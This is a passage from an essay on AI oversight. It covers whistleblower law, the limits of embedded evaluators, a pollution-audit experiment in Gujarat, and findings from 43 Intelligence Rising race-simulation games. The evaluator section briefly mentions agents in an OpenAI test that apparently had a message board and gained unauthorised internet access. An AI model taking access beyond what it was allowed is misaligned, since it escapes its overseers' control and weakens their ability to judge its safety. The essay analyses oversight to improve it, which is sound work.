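California's law forbids a developer to punish certain employees for reporting a serious danger to the public, and large developers must provide an anonymous way to report one internally. The law protects only staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents, so an ordinary engineer who discovers a problem may not qualify. It covers reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities, or people inside the company with authority over the employee or the problem, but not reports to journalists or outside evaluators. After the dispute over whether OpenAI dismissed a researcher for how he dealt with METR, an employee who reads the law carefully might decide that talking frankly to an evaluator is the riskier choice.

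Legal protection also does little about most of the reasons people keep quiet. The employees in Milliken's study mainly feared that others would see them as negative, which the law cannot prevent. A whistleblower law is more likely to help the rare person who is already determined to speak.

Embedded evaluators don't have to wait for anyone to come forward. If they had been at OpenAI in June, they might have repaired the failure of transmission by connecting the agents' message board with the unauthorised internet access that another team had seen. But they have no power to stop a test, so an executive who had heard their warning could still have kept to the schedule. According to Dahl, a usable warning needs precise evidence and a willing listener, and evaluators supply only the evidence. A right to publish, or to report directly to a regulator that can halt the work, would make them harder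 to ignore.

The evidence on audits is better, though it comes from another industry. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors often falsely reported that plants met the standard. In an experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan changed these rules for half of a group of 473 factories. They assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. Auditors under the new rules were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the plants reduced their pollution.

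This is stronger evidence than anything available on AI audits, and it suggests asking who chooses the auditor before asking how detailed the audit is. Under the White House accord, each company hires its own auditor. The comparison is limited, though, because a second inspector can check a pollution reading by measuring the same chimney again, while two competent evaluators may disagree about whether a model is safe because there is no accepted way to measure it. Random assignment would remove an auditor's reason to please the client, but it would not make a model's safety any easier to judge. Gujarat also had a regulator that could close a factory, so the owners had reason to care what the auditor wrote.

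### What 43 simulation games can show

Most of these checks have never faced a real crisis, so people have tried to learn from invented ones. In the role-playing game *Intelligence Rising*, teams represent the United States, China and large technology companies as they compete to build AI that could transform society as much as farming or the steam engine did. Each turn, the teams choose policies and research projects, some in secret, and a facilitator decides what happens. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) drew lessons from 43 games played over almost 200 hours between September 2020 and July 2024.

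In the games, companies nearly always raced when research was public. They urged governments to take safety seriously but often gave it low priority themselves. Governments reacted late. Teams signed agreements under pressure near the end and frequently broke them. In quite a few games, the losing side attacked to stop the winner. Games went better when states coordinated early or paused before the most advanced systems. In almost every game at least one team championed safety, but this did not guarantee a good outcome. Sometimes a government acted firmly at first and then turned to other matters, much as reforms decay in Betts's account.

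The rules produced some of these results. The designers set up the game so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted, and limited each team to two policy actions a turn. A government team with two actions will fall behind whatever its players believe. Players who can see the end of the game coming also have less reason to keep an agreement, because nobody will have time to punish them for breaking it, whereas real companies don't know when the race will end. Whether the final AI system was safe usually depended partly on dice rolls, so the real risk can't be estimated from the share of games that ended in disaster.

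The records are also thin. The three facilitators, who had helped design the game and also wrote the study, filled in a report form for only 17 of the 43 games and otherwise relied on memory. Even if those 17 were a random sample, an event that occurred in nine of them could occur in anywhere from about 28 to 77 percent of such games. The players were mostly young, educated Europeans and North Americans with an interest in AI risk, and five of the games took place at effective altruism conferences. Their portrayals of Chinese leaders as careful about safety showed what such players expect of China. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits.

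A game can still reveal a possibility that a planner had overlooked. Players were often shocked to find near the end that a rival had stolen their research, and many came away taking computer security more seriously. The designers also made AI progress faster in the game than they really expected, so that players would feel unprepared. That pace turned out to be closer to the truth than their own forecasts, which is a reason to rehearse events that seem too fast. The facilitators' impression is that players changed their minds, but they formed it by talking to players during and just after the game, so it is unclear whether the lesson lasts. A separate study with surveys and interviews is meant to check their impression.

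The same game could test procedures more directly. Organisers could give a randomly chosen half of the groups an agreement with inspections, or a fund that pays out automatically when a trigger is met, and keep the other rules the same. If those groups kept their agreements no better than the others, organisers would have learned at little expense that the procedure may have a flaw. If they did better, organisers would still need to check the result with people who have real money and careers at stake.
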